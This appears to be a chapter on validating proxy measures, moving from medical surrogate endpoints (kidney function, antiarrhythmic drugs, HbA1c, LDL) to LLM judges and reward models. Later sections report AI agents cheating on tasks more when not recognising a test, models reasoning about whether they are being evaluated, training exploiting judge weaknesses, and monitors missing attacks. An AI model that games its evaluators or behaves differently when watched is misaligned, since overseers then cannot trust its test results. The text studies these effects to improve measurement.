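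One of the best results so far comes from kidney trials that use the yearly change in glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood, as the surrogate. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an analysis of 66 trials. It regressed the logarithm of the hazard ratio for kidney failure and related events on how much the treatment slowed GFR loss compared with the control. The slope was −0.35 and R² was 0.97. If a treatment slows the yearly loss by 0.75 units more than the control, the predicted hazard ratio is therefore multiplied by e^(−0.35 × 0.75), or 0.77, a 23% reduction. The intercept was −0.04, so a treatment with no effect on GFR should have almost no effect on the outcome.

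Some of this agreement follows from the definition of the outcome, which included a GFR below 15 and a doubling of creatinine, a blood measurement used to estimate GFR. With a stricter outcome that excluded the doubling of creatinine, R² was still 0.92, but its interval widened to 0.56 to 0.99. Many treatments change GFR abruptly at first, and when the analysis counted only the later, steadier phase, R² for the original outcome fell from 0.97 to 0.55.

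A trial team can't work out from R² alone, even a high one, how large an improvement it needs. Statisticians use the surrogate threshold effect for this, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the outcome. They find it by drawing a prediction interval around the regression line and locating the point where the interval first excludes zero. Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms*, give an example from follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer. If half the control patients are in complete remission after 30 months, a new treatment has to raise that share by 11 percentage points to predict a significant delay in progression, so a gain of 5 points could be real but too small to support any claim about progression.

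The strength of trial-level association varies widely, as these estimates from Buyse and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues show:

| Surrogate and outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response and event-free survival, breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Disease-free and overall survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free and overall survival, colorectal cancer, earlier trials | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
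| Same measures, later analysis | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
| Three-year GFR change and kidney failure | 66 | 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00) |

The two colorectal rows show that validation is not necessarily permanent. In the earlier trials, patients whose cancer progressed had few further options, so delaying progression meant living longer. The surrogate itself did not change, but Buyse and colleagues suggest that its association with survival weakened as effective later treatments became available.

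A surrogate can also track an early outcome better than a late one. In chronic lymphocytic leukemia, Simon and colleagues report that treatment effects on residual cancer cells had a trial-level R² of 0.78 with effects on progression and 0.50 with effects on survival. The survival figure is based on few deaths, so the true gap may be smaller.

### The arrhythmia trial

The best-known example of a surrogate failing comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs reduce these beats, the surrogate in this trial, so doctors reasonably expected the drugs to save lives. The investigators selected only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or take a placebo.

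The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. In the final count, which Journal Watch (1991) summarizes, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused most of the extra deaths, with 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems also killed more patients on the drugs, 17 compared with 5.

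Fainting, nonfatal heart attacks and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so adding them as further surrogates would not have revealed the harm. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths, but they could still show that the drugs caused them because they had counted deaths in a randomized comparison.

A surrogate's success or failure in a trial is evidence about the particular treatments and patients tested, so this trial doesn't show that suppressing extra beats is always harmful. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have stretched the result to many heart conditions that the trial didn't cover.

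### Blood sugar and mortality

HbA1c is the percentage of hemoglobin that has glucose attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. High values predict many complications of diabetes. Between 2003 and 2012, all 26 diabetes trials that led to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used HbA1c as their main measure of benefit.

Low values don't always go with low mortality. Song, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Association between haemoglobin A1c and all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, followed 9,294 Koreans for a median of 15.7 years. Among people without known diabetes, and compared with those at 5.5 to 5.9%, the hazard ratios for death by initial HbA1c were:

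| HbA1c | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Below 5.0% | 1.74 |
| 5.0 to 5.4% | 1.20 |
| 5.5 to 5.9% | 1 |
| 6.0 to 6.4% | 1.50 |
| 6.5% or more | 1.62 |

Nicholas, Charlton and colleagues (2013), in *Recent HbA1c Values and Mortality Risk in Type 2 Diabetes*, also found higher odds of death at both ends among British patients with diabetes, although Song and colleagues note that some other cohorts show a steady rise. This pattern doesn't establish that lowering blood sugar is dangerous, since illness can lower HbA1c. In the Korean study, the excess mortality at the lowest values was significant only among people with liver disease or relatively few red blood cells, and the group with the lowest values had only 28 deaths.

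Randomized trials provide better evidence about treatment. ACCORD, a trial in people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease, compared standard care with intensive treatment that aimed for an HbA1c of 6.0%. More patients died in the intensive group, and the investigators ended that treatment early. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* (Orsi, Bonora and colleagues, 2020) describes a later analysis of the trial, in which intensive treatment was associated with more deaths only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. We would expect the opposite pattern if the deaths had the most obvious cause, which is that the treatment pushed blood sugar too low. Perhaps the danger came from treating people ever more aggressively when their blood sugar hardly responded. The analysis can't establish why more patients died, because it sorted them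 by what happened after randomization.

In their own study, Orsi and colleagues followed 15,656 Italian patients for an average of 7.4 years. An HbA1c below 6.5% was associated with higher mortality only in patients taking insulin or other drugs that can cause hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Their hazard ratio was 1.16 (1.03 to 1.29), compared with patients on such drugs whose HbA1c was between 6.5 and 7.5%. Patients who reached the same low values through diet, exercise or other drugs had no excess risk. Patients on the riskier drugs were also older and sicker, and statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for these differences. Still, the result illustrates a serious weakness of any proxy, which is that the same score can mean different things depending on how someone reached it.

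Baechle and colleagues ran the trial-level test on 346 comparisons from 205 trials. The slope was 0.129 (interval −0.043 to 0.302), where a positive slope means that larger reductions in HbA1c were associated with fewer deaths. Each extra percentage point of reduction was associated with a relative risk of death about 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 26% lower to 4% higher. The correlation was −0.010. Baechle and colleagues conclude that HbA1c is not a valid surrogate for mortality.

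The safer conclusion is that nobody has shown HbA1c to be a valid surrogate for mortality. The trials had a median length of 26 weeks and recorded only 361 deaths, about one per comparison, so the estimated effects on mortality are mostly noise. Even a perfect surrogate would have shown a correlation near zero. The analysis also weighted the comparisons by how precisely they measured HbA1c, not mortality. Baechle and colleagues say that a second analysis, based on absolute risks, excluded every clinically useful slope. But its upper limit was a reduction in mortality of 0.117 percentage points per point of HbA1c. Since only about 0.3% of participants died, a reduction of that size would prevent some 40% of the deaths.

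The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. Baechle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of large cardiovascular trials in which reductions in HbA1c correlated at 0.88 with reductions in major heart events. They left such trials out of their own analysis, partly because doctors could give patients in both groups other drugs to control blood sugar, which makes it hard to attribute the benefit to lower HbA1c. But this also excluded the trials with the most deaths. Either way, a drug company can't currently use a fall in HbA1c as proof that its drug prolongs life.

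### LDL cholesterol

LDL cholesterol is a much better surrogate, at least for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. A large pooled analysis of statin trials found that, in people without established cardiovascular disease, lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L reduced major vascular events by about 25%. Drugs that lower LDL in other ways also help. Evolocumab, an antibody that protects the receptors that remove LDL from the blood, significantly reduced a combined count of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes (Glerup, Schulz and colleagues, 2017, *Physiological and therapeutic regulation of PCSK9 activity in cardiovascular disease*).

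Success across several drug classes is strong evidence, because different drugs are unlikely to share a benefit unrelated to cholesterol. But that evidence doesn't extend to every drug that affects cholesterol. Taylor and colleagues point out that LDL seems to predict the benefit of fibrates, another class of lipid-lowering drugs, less well than that of statins.

The size of the benefit may also vary between groups of patients. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* (Karungi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 trials with 105,879 participants, few of whom had existing cardiovascular disease. Twelve trials tested statins alone, and the other five tested ezetimibe, bempedoic acid, a drug of the same kind as evolocumab, or ezetimibe with a statin. The relative benefit of each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL-C was 36% where 1% of untreated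 people had a cardiovascular event each year and 13% where 3% did.

The absolute benefit hardly differs, since 36% of 1% is 3.6 events avoided per 1,000 people a year, and 13% of 3% is 3.9. These figures are rough, because two of the paper's calculations don't quite agree. A 36% benefit per mmol/L implies that a reduction of about two-thirds of a mmol/L would prevent a quarter of events in the lowest-risk group, but a separate regression puts the amount at 0.36 mmol/L. The trials also differed in patients' age and illness and in length of follow-up. Even so, the result shows why the slope needs checking in each population, since LDL can reliably indicate whether a drug helps but still be a poor guide to how much.

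### The surrogate paradox

The arrhythmia drugs are an example of the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. MacCormick and colleagues list three questions by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging the risk of the paradox in advance.

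A treatment can improve the proxy and still harm people by another route. The diabetes drug troglitazone lowered blood sugar but left the market because it damaged the liver. An AI developer could likewise ask what a training change does besides raising the score.

Something else may explain why the proxy and the outcome are correlated. In the earlier example, answer length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long.

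**A treatment might improve the surrogate mainly in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it.** Suppose a drug raises a blood measurement by 5 points in 80 patients whose survival doesn't depend on it, and lowers it by 5 points in 20 patients who lose a month of life for each point it falls. The average measurement rises by 3 points, but average survival falls by a month. A model could similarly raise its average score from a judge by gaining points on casual conversation, where little is at stake, while getting worse at medical questions.

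If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", there is good reason to trust the surrogate. A "maybe" doesn't prove the surrogate invalid. The answers depend on background knowledge, which misled doctors about extra heartbeats, so the questions are most useful for deciding what to test.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues also describe how to use data from past trials to estimate the probability that the next treatment will improve the surrogate but harm the outcome. This probability depends on the size of the expected benefit as well as on how closely effects on the surrogate and the outcome correlate, so a small improvement in a very good surrogate can be riskier to act on than a large improvement in a mediocre one. For example, suppose the regression predicts a gain of 0.1 in the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed,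 the chance of harm is about 16%. With a predicted gain of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, it is about 2%, although the prediction is much less precise.

### What regulators and payers accept

Regulators accept surrogates more readily than do the agencies that decide which treatments health systems should pay for. More than half of drug approvals in the United States and Europe rely on them, according to Taylor and colleagues, and the FDA publishes a list of over 100 surrogates it may accept. The European Medicines Agency has accepted the yearly change in GFR for standard approval since September 2023.

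The FDA can also grant accelerated approval on weaker evidence and ask for proof of benefit later. It accepts complete response in breast cancer on this basis, despite the trial-level R² of 0.03. In April 2024, its cancer advisers voted unanimously to accept measurements of residual cancer cells for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma. Simon and colleagues say there was about as much supporting data as for chronic lymphocytic leukemia, where they consider the link with survival still unproven.

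Payers tend to ask for trial-level evidence, but few specify how much. Germany's assessment institute and European guidance call a correlation of at least 0.85 "high", which corresponds to an R² of at least 0.72. If a surrogate falls short, the German authorities may still accept a result that exceeds the surrogate threshold effect, but otherwise they don't count the result as proof of added benefit. Simon and colleagues call such cutoffs arbitrary and note that some statisticians would accept a correlation of 0.5. A surrogate can also pass if one applies the cutoff to the estimate but fail if one applies it to the lower end of the interval. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer passes on its estimate of 0.85 but fails on its lower end of 0.67, while the kidney measure passes on both, at 0.97 and 0.82.

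In the framework that Taylor and colleagues describe, the trials should also involve the same disease, class of treatment and comparison treatment as the new decision for the evidence to get the highest grade. This rule is sensible given what happened with fibrates and colorectal cancer, but it leaves the first drug in any new class without top-grade evidence.

Reporting standards have also become stricter. In July 2024, Manyara and colleagues published CONSORT-Surrogate, a checklist of 11 items for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. One item covers whether participants knew that the trial used a surrogate. They could not find a published trial that reported this well, so they wrote their own example. They also encourage investigators to record the true outcome as a secondary measure, so that others can later check the surrogate and look for harm.

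### Five training changes

The same design works for a judge score. In this constructed example, a team makes five separate changes to one model's training and measures the average effect of each on the judge score and on a gold measure, both on 100-point scales. The first four correct different faults in the training data, and the fifth makes answers longer.

| Training change | Gain in judge score | Gain in gold score |
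|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 5 (longer answers) | 10 | −1.0 |

For the first four changes, the slope is 0.30, the intercept is 0.05 and R² is 0.95. Each extra judge point comes with about 0.3 gold points, and a change that doesn't move the judge score should hardly affect quality. The surrogate threshold effect, using a 95% prediction interval, is a gain of about 3.4 judge points. By medical standards, the judge score would be an excellent surrogate.

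The line predicts that the fifth change will raise the gold score by 3.05 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The score instead falls by 1 point. When the team adds this result to the regression, the slope becomes about −0.1 and R² drops to 0.06. The prediction interval now includes zero at every judge score, so there is no longer a surrogate threshold effect.

Neither line summarizes all five changes well. Four of them improved quality, so the slope of −0.1 doesn't mean that raising the judge score is slightly harmful in general. But dropping the fifth as an outlier would hide the most important finding. The same choice arises in medical analyses, and the R² of 0.85 for disease-free survival comes from one that excluded an outlying trial. The team should report the regression with and without the fifth change and explain how that change differs from the others. It can then trust the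 judge for the kind of training-data corrections it tested, and require gold grades for any change that makes answers longer.

The table alone doesn't prove that length caused the failure. The fifth change also produced the largest gain in judge score, so perhaps any change that raised the score by 10 points would fail. To separate the two explanations, the team could lengthen answers just enough to raise the judge score by 2, 4 and 6 points. If quality falls each time, length is the likely cause. The team could also combine several of the data corrections until the judge score rises by 10. If quality keeps improving, the size of the gain is not the problem.

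These comparisons need enough prompts to avoid the weakness of the blood sugar analysis. If the difference in gold score between the old and new model has a standard deviation of 10 points from prompt to prompt, 100 prompts per change give a standard error of 1 point, which is as large as some of the gains in the table. The slope of 0.30 would have a standard error of about 0.22, so the team couldn't distinguish it from zero. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.2 points for the difference and about 0.045 for the slope. Noise in the judge scores also pulls the estimated slope toward zero.

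### Where the analogy with medicine fails

In some ways, AI developers can run a better test than doctors. A patient in a trial usually receives either the drug or the placebo, so, as *Informed decision‐making* explains, investigators can observe only one of the patient's two potential outcomes. A developer can give the same prompts to both the old and new models, collect several answers from each to average out random variation, and see whether quality improved on the same prompts where the judge score did. A team can therefore largely measure the answer to VanderWeele's third question. Training changes are also far quicker to test than drugs, so a team might collect 20 comparisons in the time a heart trial takes to recruit its patients.

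However, the gold measure is weaker than a count of deaths, which investigators can make without much dispute. A gold score for an essay or a research summary is itself a judgment and may contain the same mistakes as the judge's score. If the graders who assign gold scores also like long answers, the fifth change could appear to succeed.

The points on the graph are also less independent than clinical trials with different patients. Five changes to one model show how the judge behaves with that model but provide little evidence about the next one, which may write in a different style or have learned new ways to get high scores from the judge. To make a claim about models in general, the team needs to repeat the comparison on several models and treat each model as a cluster.

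The biggest difference is that a model trained on a judge score learns whatever raises that score, including ways to exploit the proxy's weaknesses, as the experiments with reward models showed. Companies also choose drugs for their effects on surrogates, but a patient's body doesn't learn to produce a misleading blood test. The next training change is therefore more likely to resemble the fifth change than the first four, especially once the team has fixed the obvious faults in its data. A prediction interval based on past changes is reliable only if the next change is a random draw from the same population, so here it will be too optimistic. The team should keep measuring the gold score on every change it intends to release.

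## When a passed or failed test misleads

A test of a proxy can give the wrong result even with a large sample and correct statistics. A bad proxy can pass because of how the tester mixed the cases, chose the gold measure or collected the outputs, and a good one can fail for similar reasons. False passes usually do more harm, since few teams recheck a proxy that has passed.

### Pooling different kinds of task

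Suppose a judge has scored 200 outputs from a coding agent, half on hard tasks and half on easy ones. The gold measure is whether the code works.

| Score | Hard tasks | Success | Easy tasks | Success | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 50% | 10 | 90% | 55.7% |
| Middle | 30 | 40% | 30 | 80% | 60.0% |
| High | 10 | 30% | 60 | 70% | 64.3% |

The success rate falls by 10 points at each step within both the hard tasks and the easy tasks, yet the overall rate rises. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group can reverse in the combined data. It happens here because the judge's score mainly reflects how easy the task was. Easy tasks make up 10 of the 70 low-scoring outputs but 60 of the 70 high-scoring ones.

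The overall curve is still the right one for finding failures in this mix of tasks. Failures are more common among the low scores, so a team looking for them should start there. But a team choosing between two answers to the same task would do better to pick the one with the lower score.

The tester can fix this by drawing a separate curve for each kind of task and averaging the curves with the same weights at every score. With equal weights, the success rates in the example are 70, 60 and 50%. The tester can correct the trend test in the same way, by computing its numerator and variance within each group and summing each across the groups. Here both groups have a numerator of −4.5, and their variances are 11.1 and 8.4, which gives z values of −1.35 and −1.55. Neither reaches the one-sided cutoff of −1.645, but the combined value of −9/√19.6, or −2.03, does. Pooling the data without separating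 the groups gives a z value of +1.03.

This removes only the differences that the tester has recorded. The finest grouping is by individual prompt, which removes every difference between prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared answers this way for 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 within prompts. According to the paper's breakdown of the variance, differences between answers to the same prompt contribute about 0.06 of the 0.47, and the rest comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers.

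When GPT-5 picked the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have made. This was partly because it used only about 20 different scores, which left two-thirds of the pairs tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised the figure from 21% to 61%, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflated the results.

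### Judges whose severity changes

Pooling is also risky when the judge applies a different standard to each group. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models grade two collections of student essays, one in Portuguese and one in English, and measured each judge's severity, or how far its scores fell below human scores for the same essays. Severity shifted between the collections by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations, depending on the judge, and the analysis flagged 5 of the 11 judges as behaving differently. The collections also differed in genre, scale and human graders, so language may not be the cause. But on the same Portuguese essays, changing only the rubric, from five separate marks to one overall mark, shifted severity by almost as much.

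If the judge is harsher on one collection of essays than another, the same score can mean different quality in each, and pooling the collections can distort the curve. When the judge is harsher on the better collection, good essays get low scores and the pooled curve flattens or even falls. When it is harsher on the weaker collection, the difference between collections makes the pooled curve steeper than the curve for either one.

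The same problem arises when a provider updates the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, on a 1,000-point scale. If a team's own model improved around the time of such an update, its better work would get lower scores, and a sound judge would appear to have a reversal. Sunkavalli proposes having both versions score a fixed set of essays. With 20 essays, this method detected four of five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

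### When the proxy and the gold measure share errors

A proxy will also pass if the gold measure has the same errors. Suppose a judge's score and a gold score are each the sum of true quality, a shared bias toward long answers, and independent error, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The two scores then correlate at 0.8 with each other, but each correlates at only 0.63 with true quality. If training makes answers longer but no better, both scores rise, and the curve looks like steady improvement.

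Recent evidence suggests that language models share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, collected the verdicts of ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the same design-effect formula that applies to repeated prompts, ten such judges provide about as much independent evidence as

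10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

judges would. Ignoring this makes small differences look certain. In one set of simulated comparisons, with 100 pairs of answers each, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time. A test that counted each pair once found one 52% of the time.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right on 91 to 93% of the pairs from one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Using another company's model as the gold measure is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors.

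Judges that agree well with people can still share errors with each other. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language models agreed with human graders nearly as well as the graders agreed with each other, yet the models shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

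Shared errors don't have to come from similar training. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that all 32 of its judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one task, 8 in another and 4 in a third. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item per task. The paper cautions that some items may be hard for every judge. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the open-weight judges' results, and the correlation among frontier judges hardly changed on one data set and fell slightly on another. Whatever the cause of shared errors, the gold measure will miss many of the proxy's mistakes.

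A small set of cases with trusted labels is enough to detect severe overlap between two judges' errors. If each judge is wrong on 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about 4.8%. In 200 trusted cases, that means about ten shared errors instead of about one. The tester should also redraw the curve for answers of similar length, or hold fixed whatever other surface feature both measures might reward. If the curve flattens, that feature was probably responsible for much of the rise.

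Hossain and colleagues found one combination of judges, frontier and open-weight, whose errors were barely correlated (0.07). But the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would be a poor gold measure. A few hundred careful human grades would be more useful.

### Test cases that differ from real use

Seeded defects cover only what a tester thought of, and the choice of cases can greatly affect the result. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the same monitor missed anywhere from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

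A curve that is steep for seeded defects but flat for failures users have reported is a warning sign. The tester should add those real failures to the test, along with the highest-scoring outputs of an optimized model. It also helps to leave one type of defect out while designing the metric and then test the metric on that type. If the metric misses it, it will probably miss other types nobody has thought of.

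The system may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving agents are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

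In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure doesn't show how much the model's behavior changed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic's report on the model for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

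*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, so a test can also make a system look less safe than it is. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong.

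A proxy's dose-response curve can reverse if an agent behaves differently in tests than in ordinary runs. Suppose an agent cheats in 34% of ordinary runs and 7% of runs it recognizes as tests, and the judge always gives cheating runs the top score even though their work is worthless. Half of the honest runs also earn the top score, and all of those are acceptable. The other half earn the next score down, and 60% of those are acceptable. In 200 test runs, 14 cheating runs and 93 honest ones earn the top score, so 87% of the top-scoring runs are acceptable and the curve rises. In 200 ordinary runs, 68 cheating runs and 66 honest ones earn the top score, so only 49% are acceptable and the curve falls. The judge is equally easy to fool in both cases, but the test includes too few cheating runs to reveal this.

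To check for this, a tester can run the same tasks with different cues about the test and its purpose, and compare the curves. If they differ, the test result won't carry over to real use. Even if the curves match, the agent may have recognized every version as a test, so the team also needs gold grades for a random sample of outputs from real use. Few teams seem to do anything similar. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 had no formal evaluation.

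### Noise in the measure used for sorting

Apart from chance reversals and awkward bins, the most common false alarm is a curve that looks too flat. If a judge gives the same answer a different score each time, some outputs reach the top bin through good luck and others land in the bottom bin through bad luck, so the average quality in both bins is closer to the overall mean than the scores suggest.

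If the noise is normally distributed and the relation is a straight line, the slope shrinks by the factor σ²/(σ² + τ²), the same as for reward models with normal errors. σ² is the variance of the judge's long-run average scores, and τ² is the variance of the noise in one score. Averaging k scores for each output divides τ² by k. If the two variances are equal, a single score gives half the true slope, and an average of four gives 80%. The correlation between two separate scores of the same outputs estimates the factor for a single score.

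Whether the flat curve is a false alarm depends on how the team uses the judge. If the team acts on single scores, the curve correctly describes the quality it will get. But replacing the judge would be a mistake if averaging a few scores would fix the problem. Averaging removes only the noise that changes from run to run. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made judges more consistent but didn't make them as accurate as trained human graders.

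Normal noise can't turn a rising curve downward, so a fall that persists in a large sample needs another explanation. But noise can hide a real fall by mixing exploits with honest work in neighboring bins.

The problem is easier to miss when the tester sorts outputs by a noisy gold measure and plots the judge's average score. Suppose true quality and the error in human ratings each have a standard deviation of 1. Essays that a human rates 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point above it in true quality. A perfect judge would score these essays 1 point below the human rating, and would score essays rated 2 points below average 1 point above the human rating. The judge would therefore seem too harsh on good essays and too lenient on bad ones.

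Sunkavalli saw this pattern in the Portuguese essays, where the judges, on average, scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. To find out how much of the pattern was real, he turned to the English essays, each of which had two independent human raters. He sorted them by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors had not affected the sorting. The pattern held for two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. A second gold grade for even part of the sample can therefore separate a real fault in the judge from an effect of noisy sorting.

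Gold measures can also be systematically wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied items with more than one reasonable rating, such as a comment that is toxic on only one reading. Raters usually have to pick one answer, and people and models may choose differently. If people choose "not toxic" for 80% of these comments and a model judge independently chooses "toxic" for 80%, they will agree on only 32%, although neither has made a mistake. When Guerdan and colleagues compared eight judges on toxicity, the judge that was best when raters could mark every reasonable answer came second to last when they had to pick one. The judge that came first under forced choice was 30% less consistent with human decisions than the true best judge. Allowing several answers, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions, avoids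 mistaking these differences in choice for judge errors.

### Features that have a best level

Some features, such as answer length and refusal rate, are good only in moderation, so quality should rise and then fall as they increase. Testing whether quality always rises with them is therefore a mistake. The distance from the feature's best level is a better proxy, and quality should rise as that distance shrinks.

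Suppose a model gets 100 requests, 20 of which are harmful, and refuses the k requests that it considers most dangerous. If it ranks them perfectly, the number it handles correctly is

100 − |k − 20|.

Out of 100 requests, models that refuse 0, 10, 20, 40 and 60 handle 80, 90, 100, 80 and 60 correctly, respectively. The refusal rate fails as a proxy above 20% because further refusals reduce the number of requests handled correctly. The distance from 20% works at every level, since models closer to that rate handle more requests correctly.

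Distance can also mislead, because a model that refuses 20 requests at random has a distance of zero but handles only about 68 correctly. It refuses about 16 harmless requests and answers about 16 harmful ones. Where possible, it is better to split the feature into parts that each have a clear direction. Here, the refusal rate should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.

The best level also varies between tasks. A factual question may need 50 words and a project plan 600, so one target length for both would penalize good answers. The tester should estimate the best level for each kind of task on one part of the data and test the distance from that level on another. Plotting answers above and below the best level separately also helps, since an answer 100 words too short may be much worse than one 100 words too long.

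This remedy suits features such as length, where nobody expects more to always be better. It isn't a reason to accept a reversal in a score that is supposed to measure quality. If a reward model's top-scoring answers are worse than those just below them, calling the peak its "best level" would hide a flaw that training could exploit.

### Selection that bends the curve

An observed curve can fall even when raising the proxy improves every output. Suppose a team uses the number of times an agent tests its code as a proxy for quality, and the agent runs more tests on harder tasks. On easy tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time with one test and 90% with three. On hard tasks, the figures are 40% and 50%. If 90 of 100 easy tasks get one test and 90 of 100 hard tasks get three, the overall success rate is 76% with one test and 54% with three, so extra testing looks harmful even though it helps on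 both kinds of task. The team can correct this by plotting separate curves for easy and hard tasks or, if it can't tell them apart, by assigning the number of tests at random.

Selection can also occur between scoring and grading. Suppose a judge gives 100 outputs a low score and 100 a high score, and 40 of the low-scoring outputs and 70 of the high-scoring ones are good. The team publishes every high-scoring output, but only the low-scoring ones an editor likes, which are 30 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. Among published outputs, 94% of the low-scoring ones are good, compared with 70% of the high-scoring ones. A tester who grades only published work would conclude that the judge gives better outputs lower scores. Repairing low-scoring answers before grading, as in the earlier example of a human editor, can create the same impression.

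The remedy is to grade a random sample taken before the selection, or to add a random sample of the rejected outputs. The editor rejected 68 outputs, 10 of which were good, so grading a random half of them would find about five good ones. Counting each graded reject twice brings the estimate for low-scoring outputs back to about 40%. A U-shaped curve in observational data, like the one between HbA1c and mortality, may also partly reflect how cases reached each level, so it doesn't prove that the feature has a best level.

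### Diagnosing a curve

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Rises overall but falls within kinds of task | Scores reflect how easy the task is | Compare answers to the same prompt, and combine curves with fixed weights |
| Falls overall but rises within kinds of task | Harder tasks get more of the dose, or the judge is harsher on the better group | Assign the dose at random, or correct severity separately for each group |
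| Shifts suddenly after a certain date | A new version of the judge, or a new mix of tasks | Score a fixed set of outputs with both versions |
| Rises against a model's grades but is flat against human grades | Shared errors, or a surface feature that both measures reward | Count shared errors on about 200 trusted cases, and hold length fixed |
| Rises with seeded damage but is flat on natural cases | Seeded defects unlike real ones | Add reported failures and outputs from an optimized model |
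| Drops once, then stays flat as damage increases | A proxy that detects damage but not its severity, or damage that is already complete | Plot the damage actually done, and add milder levels |
| Rises in tests but falls in real use | Behavior that changes under test, or different tasks | Vary the cues about the test, and grade a random sample from real use |
| Too flat, with extreme bins near the mean | Noise in the scores or in the gold grades used for sorting | Score the outputs again, and sort by one rater while comparing with another |
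| One small dip between bins | Chance, or the choice of bins | Grade more cases in those bins, and redraw the curve with other bins |
| A persistent fall at the highest scores | Exploits of the proxy | Read those outputs, and grade more of them |
| Rises, then falls over a wide range | A feature with a best level, overoptimization or selection | Test the distance from the best level on new data, or change the feature at random |
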